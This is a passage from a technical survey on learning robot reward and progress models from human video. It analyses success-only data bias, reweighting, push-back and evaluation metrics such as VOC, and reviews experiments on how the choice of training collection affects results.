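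The second condition fails for anything easier to do than to undo. Cracking an egg might take one step, which gives a distance of 1, while uncracking it is impossible and should give 50. The distance between two encoded images is the same in both directions, so no encoder can match both values. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation, though they saw no effect on practical performance.

### Carrying a full cup

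The harm from missing failures is clear when a quick method is also risky. Suppose a robot can carry a full cup to a table in one of two ways. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and an attempt that ends in a spill has a total penalty of 20.

| Method | Steps | Chance of a spill | True value | Value learned from successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 50% | −12 | −4 |
| Slow | 8 | 0% | −8 | −8 |

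The fast method's true value is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−20) = −12, so the slow method is better. But in a collection of only successful carries, every fast clip lasts four steps and every slow clip lasts eight, so the fast method looks better. VIP's discounting changes the learned values only to −3.9 and −7.5. With these costs, the ranking reverses whenever the fast method spills more than a quarter of the time but still succeeds sometimes. The costs and spill rate are invented. The example also breaks VIP's condition that each action has only one result, so the proofs don't cover it.

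The reversed values do the most damage when a developer uses them directly, for example to choose between two plans. A robot that practises with the learned score as its reward will spill some drinks, and its camera will show the puddle. Suppose its reward is the score of its final image, multiplied by 0.98 for each step it took. A full cup on the table scores 1 and a spilled one scores s. The slow method takes eight steps and never spills, so it earns 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. The fast method takes four steps and spills half the time, so it earns an average of 0.98⁴ × (1 + s)/2. The slow method therefore earns more only if s is below about 0.84.

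Successful clips don't determine s, the score for a spilled cup, because none of them contains one. The network could easily give 0.9 to a cup in the right place beside a small puddle. Practice can therefore correct the ranking only if the model happens to score an unfamiliar image low enough.

### What reweighting can repair

If a collection keeps only one in ten of the spills that occur, a developer can count each of those spills ten times, which restores the fast method's true value of −12. Without these weights, its value would be (−4 − 20 × 0.1)/1.1 ≈ −5.5, and it would still rank above the slow method. An unweighted collection would have to keep more than a third of the spills to rank the two methods correctly.

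Reweighting can correct for selection by success only if the weights depend on the outcome. Weights based only on what an image shows multiply all the squared errors for that image by the same number, which doesn't change the prediction that minimizes their sum. Balancing a collection by country or type of kitchen may help a network that would otherwise neglect the rarer ones, but the success rate in every state would still be 1. Weighting by outcome also requires knowing how many failures are missing, which can't be determined from the remaining videos alone.

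Small keep rates make the estimate unreliable. If people spill 500 drinks and the organisers keep one spill in a hundred, about five clips remain, each with a weight of 100. By chance, three or seven might remain instead, and the developer would estimate 300 or 700 spills. If the organisers keep no spills, the weight is undefined (1/0) and there are no clips to weight.

The same limit applies to coverage bias. A developer can give more weight to videos of three left-handed participants, but reweighting can't help if the dataset has none. Mirroring videos of right-handed people may be a good substitute, since it produces plausible left-handed movements. Mirroring relies on an assumption about how bodies move rather than on reweighting, and no similar transformation can turn a video of a full cup into a video of a spill.

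Positive-unlabelled learning is a more promising reply, because it needs no labelled failures. It combines known successes with an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, such as the robot's own practice attempts. If a fraction π of the mixture succeeded, then for any image x

P(success | x) = π × (share of x among successes) / (share of x in the mixture).

Suppose 30% of the practice attempts succeed, and a puddle appears in 1% of the final images of known successes but in 30% of the final images in the mixture. The chance that an attempt ending in a puddle succeeded is then 0.3 × 0.01/0.3, or 1%, and calculating it doesn't require anyone to label puddles.

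The formula assumes that the developer can estimate π and that the known successes look like the unlabelled ones in the mixture. The second assumption is harder to satisfy with human video, because people's successes show hands and the robot's show grippers. The unlabelled attempts must also include failures. If the developer draws them from another collection of successes, the method has no failures to learn from.

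### Which objectives survive

When the robot's reward for each step is the increase in a score, the payments between a first image with score S₀ and a last image with score Sₙ add up to

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ − S₀.

When the rewards along a sequence of images are added up without discounting, everything between the first and last images cancels out. Ma and colleagues note that, in their planning experiments, the score of a sequence of actions depends only on how close its last image is to the goal. Discounting future rewards makes the intermediate images count a little, but only through their own closeness to the goal. For scores based on single images, this is true however good the training data is, so some of the limits in the table would remain even if the collection included every failure.

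| Objective | Example | Can a time-based reward learned from successes express it? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a visible end state | Open a drawer | Yes | Assumes clips end at the goal and people go there fairly directly |
| Keeping a condition | Hold a tray level | Yes, if the robot earns the score itself at every step and not its increase | Algebra, plus an assumed low score for a tilted tray |
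| Avoiding harm | Don't scald anyone | No, without outside information | Algebra, if no clip shows the harm |
| Leaving things alone | Don't knock over the vase | Perhaps, with a goal photograph | Depends on what the encoder retains |
| Gentleness | Close the drawer softly | No | Algebra, if both methods leave the same final image |
| Quality | Wipe the table clean | Partly | Depends on when people stop |
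| Activity with no endpoint | Play with the dog | No | Algebra, if the scene has no trend over time |
| Undoing or repeating | Wash three plates | Not from single images | Algebra |

### End states and steady conditions

Opening a drawer suits these methods because a successful clip contains most of the images the model needs. If a robot pulls the handle and the drawer doesn't move, the robot's camera shows a closed drawer, which also appears at the start of every successful clip and gets a low score there. Leaving failures out of the training videos therefore does little harm when a failed attempt looks like an unfinished one. It does more harm when failure creates a scene that successful clips don't show, such as a drawer with its handle torn off.

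Tasks that maintain a condition are different because success means that nothing changes. If someone holds a tray level for ten seconds, nearly identical frames receive labels from 0 to 1, which average about 0.5. A reward equal to the increase in score then gives the robot nothing for holding the tray level. If tilting the tray lowers the score, the robot loses that amount once and regains all of it when it straightens the tray.

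A developer can fix this by rewarding the robot at every step for how closely the scene matches a photograph of a level tray. Tilting the tray half the time would then reduce the total reward by up to half. This needs no new video, although the score for a tilted tray is still a guess if the clips never show one. The reward still can't represent conditions that a camera cannot detect, such as the temperature inside a pan.

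### Avoiding harm

If one reward function subtracts 1 per step and another does the same but also subtracts 1,000 for scalding someone, the two give the same total to any clip without a scald. No amount of footage without scalds can therefore distinguish them. This holds whether organisers removed the scalds or none happened.

Developers often add negative examples from other tasks. For each stretch of video, VIP adds three pairs of consecutive frames from other videos, and training pushes them away from the goal. This should teach the model to reject the wrong room or the wrong object. A classifier that separates one task's images from the rest estimates how common an image is in the first group relative to the second. Tea poured over someone's hand appears in neither the successful tea-making clips nor the clips of drawers used as negatives, so the ratio is 0/0 and the data don't determine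 the score. The network might well give a high score because the scene looks like tea-making.

Altering the successful clips has a similar weakness. ReWiND, a reward model for robots, learns to predict the t/T label for ordinary recordings and 0 for versions that its developers have shuffled or otherwise altered. Tian and colleagues object that altered successes do not faithfully represent the failures that arise as a robot reacts to its surroundings. Shuffling also cannot create a puddle that none of the original frames shows.

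People's choices are better evidence about harm they have avoided. If someone could carry a cup quickly but takes the slow way nine times out of ten, an observer might infer that the fast way has a hidden risk. This inference assumes that the person knows about the risk and is free to choose. Time-based labels lose this evidence because they record only that the careful way took longer.

Methods that compare how often images occur can retain some information about discarded failures. Yang and colleagues penalise unfamiliar frames by adding α log(D/(1 − D)) to the reward, where D is their second network's estimate of the probability that an image came from a demonstration and α sets the term's weight. If the network is accurate, D/(1 − D) equals the image's frequency in the demonstrations divided by its frequency in the robot's attempts. For example, if people carry the cup 100 times slowly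 and 100 times quickly, and organisers discard 50 fast attempts because they spilled, 100 slow clips and 50 fast ones remain. If the robot tries both speeds equally often, the slow images earn α log 2 more than the fast ones. This difference reflects the discarded spills, but it would disappear if the organisers then equalised the number of slow and fast clips, as organisers of staged collections often do.

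This term also heavily penalises a puddle the robot has made, because the demonstrations contain no puddles. It would penalise a harmless blue cup in the same way if all the demonstrators used white ones. The resulting objective is to stay close to what the demonstrators did, which is safer than pursuing progress alone but is not the same as avoiding harm.

A stronger reply relies on language. A vision-language model may have learned from text that boiling water burns people, and this can settle the choice between the two reward functions when the video cannot. The user can also ask for the tea "without spilling". But the model also has to estimate roughly how bad a spill is, because in the cup example the slow method is better only if the penalty for a spilled attempt is greater than the penalty for 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores of such models, when used without further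 training, as semantic priors and not calibrated measures of progress. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that one of these methods applies generic criteria instead of the user's own. A later section covers tests of how well these models score flawed attempts.

### PROGRESSOR's push-back

A robot's own practice can supply the images that successful footage lacks. PROGRESSOR uses them in a refinement that Ayalew and colleagues call push-back. While the robot practises, the progress model continues to train on demonstrations with their usual labels. It also trains on triplets of start, current and goal images from the robot's attempts. The target for each triplet is 0.9μ, where μ is the model's own progress estimate.

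An image that appears only in the robot's attempts loses about 10% of its score each time the model fits the new target, so after seven rounds it has less than half its original score. An image of a puddle that began at 0.9 would soon drop far enough for the slow method of carrying the cup to score higher, without anyone labelling a spill.

An image that also appears in the demonstrations settles at a compromise. If its demonstration label is y and a fraction w of its training examples come from the robot, its score settles where μ = (1 − w)y + 0.9wμ, which gives

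μ = (1 − w)y / (1 − 0.9w).

With equal numbers of examples, the image keeps 91% of its proper score. If the robot supplies nine out of ten examples, the image keeps only 53%. Push-back doesn't depend on the outcome, so it lowers scores for the robot's successes as well as its failures. Ayalew and colleagues suspect this is why performance declined on a simple reaching task, where the robot had already learned to behave much like the demonstrations.

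The refinement assumes that whatever the robot does deserves less credit than the model currently gives it, which is reasonable early in training but less so later. A more basic objection, when it comes to harm, is that the robot has to spill the drink before push-back can lower the score of a spill. That is acceptable with water on a test bench but not with boiling water near a child.

Ayalew and colleagues used push-back only in simulation, where the demonstrations came from a scripted version of the same robot. For the model trained on EPIC-KITCHENS, they instead used frames from unrelated videos as negatives. If push-back were combined with human video, a model could learn to lower the score of any image that contains a gripper. Yang and colleagues report a related weakness in their second network, which is sensitive to background changes.

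### Leaving things alone

A goal photograph may specify more than the user intended. If it shows an open drawer with a vase on top and the robot knocks the vase over, the final image will differ from the photograph, but whether the robot's score falls depends on the encoder. An object that stays still throughout a clip doesn't indicate how much time is left, so representing it is useful in training mainly for distinguishing that video from others. Any protection for the vase is therefore a by-product of training, and neither the algebra nor VIP's proofs guarantee it. A goal given only in words, such as "open the drawer", doesn't mention the vase.

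People also disturb things while completing a task. Someone might push a chair aside to reach the drawer and never put it back. The t/T label rises while the chair moves, so the model could learn to reward moving furniture.

*Shaping embodied agent behavior with activity-context priors from egocentric video* (Nagarajan and Grauman, 2021) derives a time-independent reward from human video. Its software finds the objects that people handle together in EPIC-KITCHENS and calculates, for each object, the share of its pairings that involves each other object. A simulated household robot gets a bonus for using an object when the things usually paired with it are nearby, such as turning on a tap with a pan in the sink. It gets this bonus only once per interaction. A separate reward defines the task, giving 10 points for reaching the goal and subtracting 0.01 for each step.

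Successful footage suits this method well because it shows how people prepare for an activity. But the bonus cannot represent that two things should stay apart, because it is a sum of shares, which are never negative. Bleach and salad would get 0 because people avoid putting them together, and so would a whisk and a doormat, which nobody has any reason to combine. Since Nagarajan and Grauman intended the bonus only as a guide to exploration, the separate task reward would have to penalize putting bleach on salad.

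### Gentleness and quality

Closing a drawer softly and slamming it can produce the same first and last images, so a reward based on the increase in score gives both the same total. If the developer discounts future rewards or penalizes each step, slamming becomes the better choice because it is quicker. Adding failed attempts to the training video would not change this. A method that compares movements, such as Verghese and Atkeson's, could give the slam a lower score, provided the people in its training clips closed drawers gently.

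The quality of the result is easier to represent, as long as people differ in when they stop. Suppose two-thirds of the people wiping a table continue until it is clean, and the table is streaky 80% of the way through their clips. The others stop when the table is streaky, so their clips give that state a progress of 1. If each clip has the same number of streaky frames, the model learns a score of (2/3) × 0.8 + (1/3) × 1 ≈ 0.87 for a streaky table. A clean table scores 1, so the robot can still gain by continuing to wipe.

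Selection can help in this case. If the organisers discard the clips that end with streaks, the score of a streaky table falls to 0.8, which strengthens the incentive to finish. If everyone in the collection stops early, the score rises to 1 and the incentive disappears.

### No endpoint, or the same scene twice

In a video of someone playing with a dog, t/T measures how close each frame is to the moment the person switches off the camera. If the play looks much the same from beginning to end, every image gets an average label of about 0.5 and the robot earns no reward for playing. VIP would use the last frame as the goal, even if it happened to show the dog in mid-air. This limitation comes from using time as the label, not from using human video. A classifier like DVD, which judges whether two videos show the same activity, could reward playing without needing the activity to have an end.

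Some tasks have an end that looks like the beginning. To fetch a spoon, a person opens a drawer, takes the spoon and closes the drawer. If the camera shows only the front of the drawer, the first and last images are identical. The first is labeled 0 and the last 1, so a single-image model learns 0.5 for both, and the total reward for the task is zero. VIP would score a robot that did nothing as perfectly successful if it were given the last image as its goal.

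PROGRESSOR handles such conflicts by widening its bell curve. Fitting one curve to labels of 0 and 1 gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. The reward is the mean minus 0.4 times the entropy, a measure of the curve's spread. Making the curve ten times as wide lowers the reward by 0.4 × ln 10 = 0.92, almost the entire progress scale, so the robot has a strong incentive to avoid ambiguous images even when they are part of the task. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit tasks whose images recur in cycles.

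For washing three identical plates, the model also has to count. The sink may look the same after one plate as after two, so the model has to use earlier images, as some models in Zhang and colleagues' survey do. But a model with access to earlier images can also estimate progress from elapsed time instead of from the plates.

Rewards that cancel out have one advantage for repeated actions. A robot that keeps opening and closing a drawer gains and loses the same amount each time, so it cannot accumulate reward by repeating the cycle. If a developer ignored the losses to encourage progress, the robot could get more reward from opening the drawer over and over than from fetching the spoon.

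## Experiments on what progress models take from the picture

The formulas above describe an ideal network, but a real one learns from a limited number of clips and can lower its training error by using any cue that correlates with the label. For a t/T label, the easiest cue to use is the frame number, so a model could predict progress fairly well without learning what a half-finished task looks like.

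Researchers had earlier found a similar problem in networks trained to name the action in a video, which can often predict "swimming" from the pool alone. *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) proposed measuring this bias by how much a classifier that uses only one kind of cue beats chance. If chance is 10% and the scene alone gives 40%, the bias is log(40/10). The paper also introduced Diving48, a dataset of competition dives with similar backgrounds, so that a classifier has to use the diver's movements. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi and colleagues, 2019) trained networks so that their internal features revealed little about the scene, and so that their predictions became uncertain when software masked out the person. These networks reportedly did better on new datasets. This summary follows common accounts of both papers and needs checking against the originals.

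### Five networks against a frame counter

In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) tested whether progress models use the picture at all. The models had to estimate progress at each frame without being given the video's length.

They compared five networks with three baselines that ignore the picture. Always answering 50% gives an average error of 25.0 percentage points, because true progress runs evenly from 0 to 100. Random answers give 33.3 points, the average distance between two random positions on that scale. The frame-counting baseline predicts the average progress of the training videos at the same frame number:

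prediction for frame i = (1/Nᵢ) × Σ (i/lₘ),

where the sum covers the Nᵢ training videos with at least i frames and lₘ is the length of video m. Suppose the training videos have 50, 100 and 200 frames. At frame 40 they are 80%, 40% and 20% complete, so the baseline predicts 47% for frame 40 of any new video. The more alike the videos are in length, the better this works.

| Collection | Contents | Error of frame counting | Networks trained on real video and on noise |
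|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101-24 | 24 activities, such as cliff diving and walking the dog | 14.2% | Noise as good or better for four of the five |
| Breakfast | 10 cooking activities by 52 people in 18 kitchens | 16.6% | Noise as good or better for all five |
| Cholec80 | 80 keyhole operations to remove a gallbladder | 11.9% | Real video better |

De Boer and colleagues trained each network once on the real videos and once on videos in which random noise replaced every frame. Noise provides no visual information about the activity, but a network with a memory can still count the frames that have passed. ResNet-LSTM, ProgressNet and RSDNet had such a memory. ResNet-2D received one image at a time, and UTE received a window of 16 frames.

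When trained on noise, the two networks without a memory always predicted 50%, while ResNet-LSTM and RSDNet came close to the frame-counting baseline. When trained on real video, the latter two did worse. Their errors rose to about 25% on UCF101-24 and above 25% on Breakfast, so a constant guess would have been at least as accurate. The networks did well on the videos they had trained on and badly on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised details of particular videos.

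On UCF101-24, ProgressNet was the only network that real video helped. The paper contradicts itself on whether it helped enough to beat frame counting, and it gives the networks' errors only as bars in a chart.

A second experiment made frame counting useless during training. The researchers cut segments with random start and end points from the videos and varied their speed, so a frame's position in its segment revealed little about its position in the activity. On UCF101-24, all five networks did about as well as a constant guess. ProgressNet's error was 25.9%. Its developers had reported the equivalent of about 22.8%, but frame counting has a lower error than either. When the researchers replaced each picture with an image encoding its frame number, all five networks improved on UCF101-24 and Breakfast.

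### Surgery and the progress bar

Surgery videos gave better results because they all show the same operation, look much alike and contain clear landmarks. In two example videos, the networks lowered their progress estimates when the first instrument appeared, which marks the start of the procedure, and adjusted them again when the surgeon brought in the collection bag near the end. A frame counter could not make these adjustments. Even so, only ResNet-LSTM and RSDNet beat frame counting on the full surgery videos, and only slightly.

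On random segments of surgery, the networks' errors were close to those of frame counting. This is arguably a mildly encouraging result, although De Boer and colleagues treat it as another disappointing one. A network that sees a single image has no frames to count, so if it matches frame counting, the image must be about as informative as the frame number.

To check that the networks could learn from pictures, the researchers made 1,000 tiny videos of a progress bar filling up. The videos lasted from 19 to 145 frames, so counting frames gave an error of 12.9%. The bars also changed speed, so a bar could look slightly more than a quarter full when only 22.2% of the video had passed. All five networks beat frame counting, with plotted errors no higher than 4%. UTE did best because its window included seven future frames.

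De Boer and colleagues conclude that progress prediction is ill-posed on the three real collections, but their control doesn't fully support this. It shows that the networks can predict progress from a bar on a plain background. Kitchen videos could still contain plenty of evidence of progress that the networks missed because they were too weak or had too few examples. According to the paper, the networks also received no instruction naming the activity, whereas a reward model normally has a stated goal. And some of the UCF101-24 activities, such as walking the dog, have no endpoint.

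The advice to report a frame-counting baseline is sound whatever the reason for the failure. Without that baseline, an error of 17% on Breakfast would look like a clear improvement on 25%, even though frame counting, which ignores what the frames show, has a slightly lower error than 17%.

### Labels from steps instead of the clock

Later work has had more success by changing the labels used for testing. Donahue and Elhamifar (2024), in *Learning to Predict Activity Progress by Self-Supervised Video Alignment*, define true progress by the annotated steps of a task. Each step counts equally, and progress rises evenly within a step and stops while the person does something irrelevant, such as answering the phone.

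Their method trains an encoder so that the same step looks similar in different people's videos. It adds up the distances between consecutive encoded frames and divides the sum by the average total for that task's training videos. On EgoProceL, a collection of egocentric videos of step-by-step tasks, its average error was 13.6%, compared with 34.0% to 36.2% for three earlier alignment methods. On COIN's instructional videos, its error was 21.4%, compared with 22.7% to 28.7% for the others. These errors cannot be compared with de Boer and colleagues' because the labels differ.

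Donahue and Elhamifar use one video of someone making a pizza to illustrate how their method compares with a time-based estimate. Over the seven frames they show, their method is off by about 4 points on average and the time-based estimate by about 14. One video is very little evidence, and this cook finished in about 69% of the average time, which puts any method based on elapsed time at a disadvantage.

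Another weakness of the method for reward learning is that its progress estimate can't fall, because distances are never negative. If someone unrolled the dough and rolled it up again, both actions would add to the estimate.

### A measure that a stopwatch can pass

Many tests of reward models measure only the order of the scores. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a video and the frames' true order in time. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, a paper with the same first author as VIP. For n frames with no tied scores, Spearman's version is

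VOC = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its position in time. The result runs from −1 to 1.

If the scores rise throughout the video, every d is 0 and VOC is 1, whatever the scores are. A model whose scores go from 0.01 to 0.05 gets the same VOC as one whose scores go from 0 to 1. Using elapsed time as the score would also give a VOC of 1, so a high VOC on a successful video doesn't show whether a model recognises progress or only measures elapsed time. De Boer and colleagues' frame-counting baseline might score slightly below 1, because its prediction can drop when a short training video leaves the average. In the example above, it falls from 58% at frame 50 to 38% at frame 51.

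On a video with a setback, the stopwatch scores higher than a perfect model. Suppose that over six frames, someone stacking blocks reaches 20%, 40% and 60% of the task, knocks some blocks off and drops to 30%, then recovers to 50% and 80%. A model that reports exactly these values has d values of 0, 1, 2, −2, −1 and 0. Their squares add up to 10, so the model's VOC is 1 − 60/210 = 0.71, while the stopwatch still gets 1.

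Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that tests using only successful, steadily advancing demonstrations cannot separate progress from elapsed time. One response is to restrict VOC to successes and measure failures differently. For failures, *ProcVLM* (2026) finds the earliest frame at which predicted progress peaks and compares it with the point where a human annotator placed the failure. A model that tracks only elapsed time peaks at the last frame, so if an attempt went wrong 60% of the way through, its error is 40% of the video's length. The measure still ignores the size of the scores, so a model that gave 0.99 just before the failure would get a perfect result as long as it peaked there.

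Another response is to build labels that can fall. For their ReSTEP robot recordings, Wang and colleagues lower the progress label during each marked error, no faster than it had been rising, and then let it climb back to the end of the stage. If progress was 0.40 and rising by 0.01 per frame, a ten-frame error takes it down to 0.30. This is much better than a label that always rises, but the size of the drop still depends on how long the error lasts, so a brief error that ruins the task would lower the label less than a long but harmless one.

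### Shuffling the frames

When Ma, Hejna and colleagues showed a vision-language model a video in order and asked how complete the task was at each frame, the answers rose steadily whatever the video contained. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames so that the model can't infer progress from their order.

GVL takes 30 frames from a video and gives the model the first one, labeled 0% complete. The model then receives the rest in random order and describes each one before estimating its completion percentage. Software restores the estimates to the original frame order and calculates VOC. The first frame stays in place because many videos, such as one of a drawer opening, would also make sense backwards.

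The comparison with unshuffled frames is good evidence that the shortcut was real. Without shuffling, the VOC scores of successful and failed robot attempts had almost the same distribution, and VOC was high even when the instruction described a different task. With shuffling, the distributions separated, and the correct instruction produced the highest VOC on 9 of 13 tasks. When the model judged frames one at a time instead of together, average VOC on a set of robot recordings called RT-1 fell from 0.74 to −0.08.

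The published scores for robot video vary widely. The table gives the average scores for four collections with each of two vision-language models, based on 20 sampled videos per collection.

| Robot collection | VOC with Gemini 1.5 Pro | VOC with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| QT-Opt | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| RoboNet | −0.85 | 0.24 |

Ma and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign of poor footage, which is plausible for RoboNet because its robots mostly moved without a task. But footage alone can't explain a change from −0.85 to 0.24. They attribute a cluster of scores at exactly −1 to models refusing to answer or not following the required format, so RoboNet's average may reflect refusals more than the order of the frames.

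GVL did much worse on 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress. Its median VOC was 0.12, rising to 0.37 after it was given one solved example of the same task.

Ma and colleagues report no VOC scores for human video. They used recordings of people only as solved examples, and found that one of these improved the scores for a robot doing the same task. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to a benchmark that includes both robots and people. Open models achieved only about 70% of the performance of closed ones, but this overall figure doesn't show how well either group handled human video.

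Shuffling the frames stops a model from using their order to estimate progress, but it leaves other shortcuts. A model could give higher scores to frames that look less like the first one, which would usually produce a positive VOC on a successful video. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with tests that use the last frame as the goal, where simple image similarity can produce rising scores. They also warn that VOC suits tasks with a single natural order and may not work for wiping or stirring.

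### Playing the video backwards

*RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) checks for the shortcut in another way, by measuring VOC on each video played forwards and then backwards. Predicted progress should fall when the video is reversed, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would score 1 forwards and −1 backwards. On the human recordings in EgoDex, with scores multiplied by 100, the best RoboBrain model scored 80.67 forwards and 81.12 backwards.

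General-purpose models were less consistent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored as high as 98.42 on videos played forwards, but none of the general-purpose models scored above 76.31 on reversed ones. Part of that forward score probably came from the order of the frames, though reversed videos also look unnatural, which could confuse a model that does use the picture.

The backward test is useful only for models that take several frames at once as input. If a model scores each image separately, reversing the video doesn't change any of its scores, whether or not those scores reflect progress on the task. EgoDex's short, staged clips are also a fairly easy case.

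### Taking the hand out of the picture

A progress model that sees only one image cannot count frames, so its errors and successes must come from the picture. In *Look Ma, No Hands!*, Chang and colleagues trained single-image models for drawers, cupboards and fridges on EPIC-KITCHENS clips and varied what the picture contained.

For the test, the researchers replaced the human hand with a reacher-grabber, a claw on a stick for picking things up. Someone wearing a head-mounted camera used the grabber to open drawers and cupboards ten times each and fridges five times. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between predicted progress and frame order, a measure also called VOC.

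The experiments compared three kinds of input: the original image, the image with the hand or claw erased, and that edited image with a green dot where the highest point of the hand or claw had been. Software did the erasing and filled the gap, using earlier frames to reconstruct what was behind the hand or claw.

| Input | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
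| Hand or claw removed | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Hand or claw removed, position marked | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

Even the original images gave correlations above 0.5, so these models had learned something visual that transferred from hands to a claw. The tasks may explain why this result is more hopeful than de Boer and colleagues'. Opening a drawer is a short action with a visible endpoint, and each model had to learn only one such action.

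Removing the hand raised the average by 0.047. The original model may have relied on the hand's appearance as a sign of progress, or the unfamiliar claw may have disrupted its predictions. Testing the models on new human clips with and without the hand would help separate these explanations. Marking the position added only 0.009, which is too little to rely on with 25 test recordings and no published margins of error. The fridge scores barely changed, perhaps because an opening fridge door alters so much of the picture that the hand matters less.

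Chang and colleagues also used the drawer rewards to train a real robot. It had to learn how far to extend its arm before grasping the handle, and it learned best with the reward that marked the gripper's position. But the robot had only this distance to learn, so it may not have needed a very accurate reward.

None of the three inputs removes camera movement. People often lean towards a drawer to reach the handle and step back as they pull it open, so the distance to the drawer could itself indicate progress. The test recordings contain the same clue because they also came from a camera worn by a person. A wall-mounted camera would not move with the action, so a model that relied on this clue would probably do worse on its footage.

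## Experiments that change the training collection

To measure how much the choice of footage matters, researchers have to change the collection and keep the training method fixed. Several teams have done this, but they tested how well a model recognises actions or how well a robot policy performs, not how well a model assigns rewards. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about reward models, and are most relevant where the tested model and a reward model must do the same task, such as finding a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen.

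### A million images from each of five collections

By 2023, most teams that trained image encoders for robot manipulation relied mainly on Ego4D. Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023), in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, tested whether Ego4D was the best choice. They drew a million images at random from each of five collections and trained the same type of encoder on each set, using a method that hides three-quarters of a picture and has the network fill in the missing part. They then trained each encoder, together with a small policy network, to copy human-steered demonstrations of each task. The tasks on the real robot were stacking blocks, pouring almonds into a bowl and using a toaster, with 50 demonstrations of each.

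The last column of the table shows a second experiment. It started from a mixture of 200,000 images from each collection and added another million from one of them.

| Collection | Contents | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot, mixture plus this collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | YouTube clips of many human actions | 69% | 44% | 43% |
| ImageNet | Web photographs, mostly of single objects | 72% | 41% | 35% |
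| 100 Days of Hands | YouTube videos of hands using household objects | 67% | 38% | 60% |
| RoboNet | Robots moving objects in a bin | 65% | 30% | 36% |
| Ego4D | Daily life from a worn camera | 74% | 28% | 36% |

Training on Ego4D gave the highest success rate in simulation and the lowest on the real robot. Dasari and colleagues point out that frames from the same Ego4D video look alike, and that objects such as cups and blocks are rare because nobody balanced the dataset's contents. The real robot's camera also had an outside view, so Ego4D's worn-camera footage had no viewpoint advantage.

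The real-robot averages have standard errors of about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the 16-point gap between Kinetics and Ego4D is therefore √(7.1² + 6.9²), or 9.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Egocentric footage had no clear advantage in this experiment, but the results are weak evidence that it is worse.

The second experiment gives somewhat stronger evidence that content matters. The mixture alone gave a 41% success rate, and doubling every part of it did not change that. Adding a million images from 100 Days of Hands instead raised the rate to 60%, about two standard errors above the doubled mixture, which had the same total number of images.

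### More sources, and the same footage used differently

Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, combined ImageNet with over 4,000 hours of egocentric video from seven sources. They trained encoders on four selections from this pool, the largest with over 5.6 million images, and tested them on 17 simulated tasks that ranged from walking to handling objects. The selections differed in both size and variety, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

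Larger and more varied selections did better on average. VC-1, the largest encoder trained on all the data, beat the best earlier encoder by 1.2% on average but was not the best on every task. When the task was for a robot to pick up an object from a cluttered surface, the best selection contained only video of people handling things. VC-1's training data included web photographs, so its success doesn't show that egocentric video is better than other kinds.

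The same study compared R3M and VIP, which learned from the same Ego4D frames with different training objectives. R3M succeeded 73% of the time on tasks for a simulated robot hand, compared with 54% for VIP. VIP did better at finding a place from a photograph, succeeding 49% of the time compared with 31% for R3M. If the training objective can change the results this much, a ranking of collections found with one method may not hold for another.

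### New activities in new places

Some collections show an activity in only one or two countries. *What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?* (2023) tests whether a model that has learned an action such as cutting can recognise it in a new activity and a new location. Its dataset, ARGO1M, is commonly reported to contain 1.1 million Ego4D clips from 10 activities and 13 locations, with ten test sets that each pair an unseen activity with an unseen location. Existing recognition models reportedly perform poorly on these tests. These details, and the exact loss of accuracy, need checking against the paper.

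The paper's own method reconstructs each training video from clips of other activities and locations, which encourages the network to learn features they share. It consistently beat the methods it was compared with, so at least some of what a model learns from videos of a cook can help it recognise a mechanic's actions. The tests cover only recognising an action such as cutting, not judging whether the person has finished it.

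### The same trial in several laboratories

For their EgoVerse collection, Punamiya and colleagues repeated one experiment on three robots in different laboratories. Two had pairs of arms with grippers, mounted differently, and the third was a humanoid with fingered hands. Each policy learned from demonstrations on its own robot, plus eight hours of human video from four sites and two hours filmed with that robot's objects and surroundings.

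Adding the human video improved scores by up to 30%, both in familiar conditions and with new objects and rooms, except that one robot got worse at packing groceries. The people in the videos opened the bag with both hands before filling it, whereas that robot held the bag open with one gripper and filled it with the other. Punamiya and colleagues suspect this mismatch caused the decline.

They also tested the two kinds of human video separately. Neither the eight hours of varied video nor the two hours of matching video improved the policy much alone. Adding two hours of varied video to the matching video helped, and adding eight helped more.

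One laboratory then held the amount of video fixed and varied the number of people in it. In a single room, it divided two hours of video among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people, so each person's share fell from 120 minutes to 7.5. The model generally predicted a new person's hand movements better when it was trained on more people. A similar trial in eight rooms compared 4, 8 and 12 people, with a stated total of eight hours of video for each group. The published recording times imply that the 12-person version had only six hours (12 people × 8 rooms × 3.75 minutes), yet it gave the best predictions.

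Adding rooms improved predictions more consistently than adding people. With 16 people fixed, the laboratory varied the number of rooms and the minutes recorded in each, so one hour of footage could come from a single room or from 16 rooms at 3.75 minutes each. Filming in more rooms reduced the error in unfamiliar rooms, while extra footage of the same rooms eventually added little. When the laboratory varied rooms and people together, using eight people instead of four improved predictions for folding clothes but made them slightly worse for placing a cup on a saucer. These trials measured only the prediction of human movement, so they don't show that a robot would do better.

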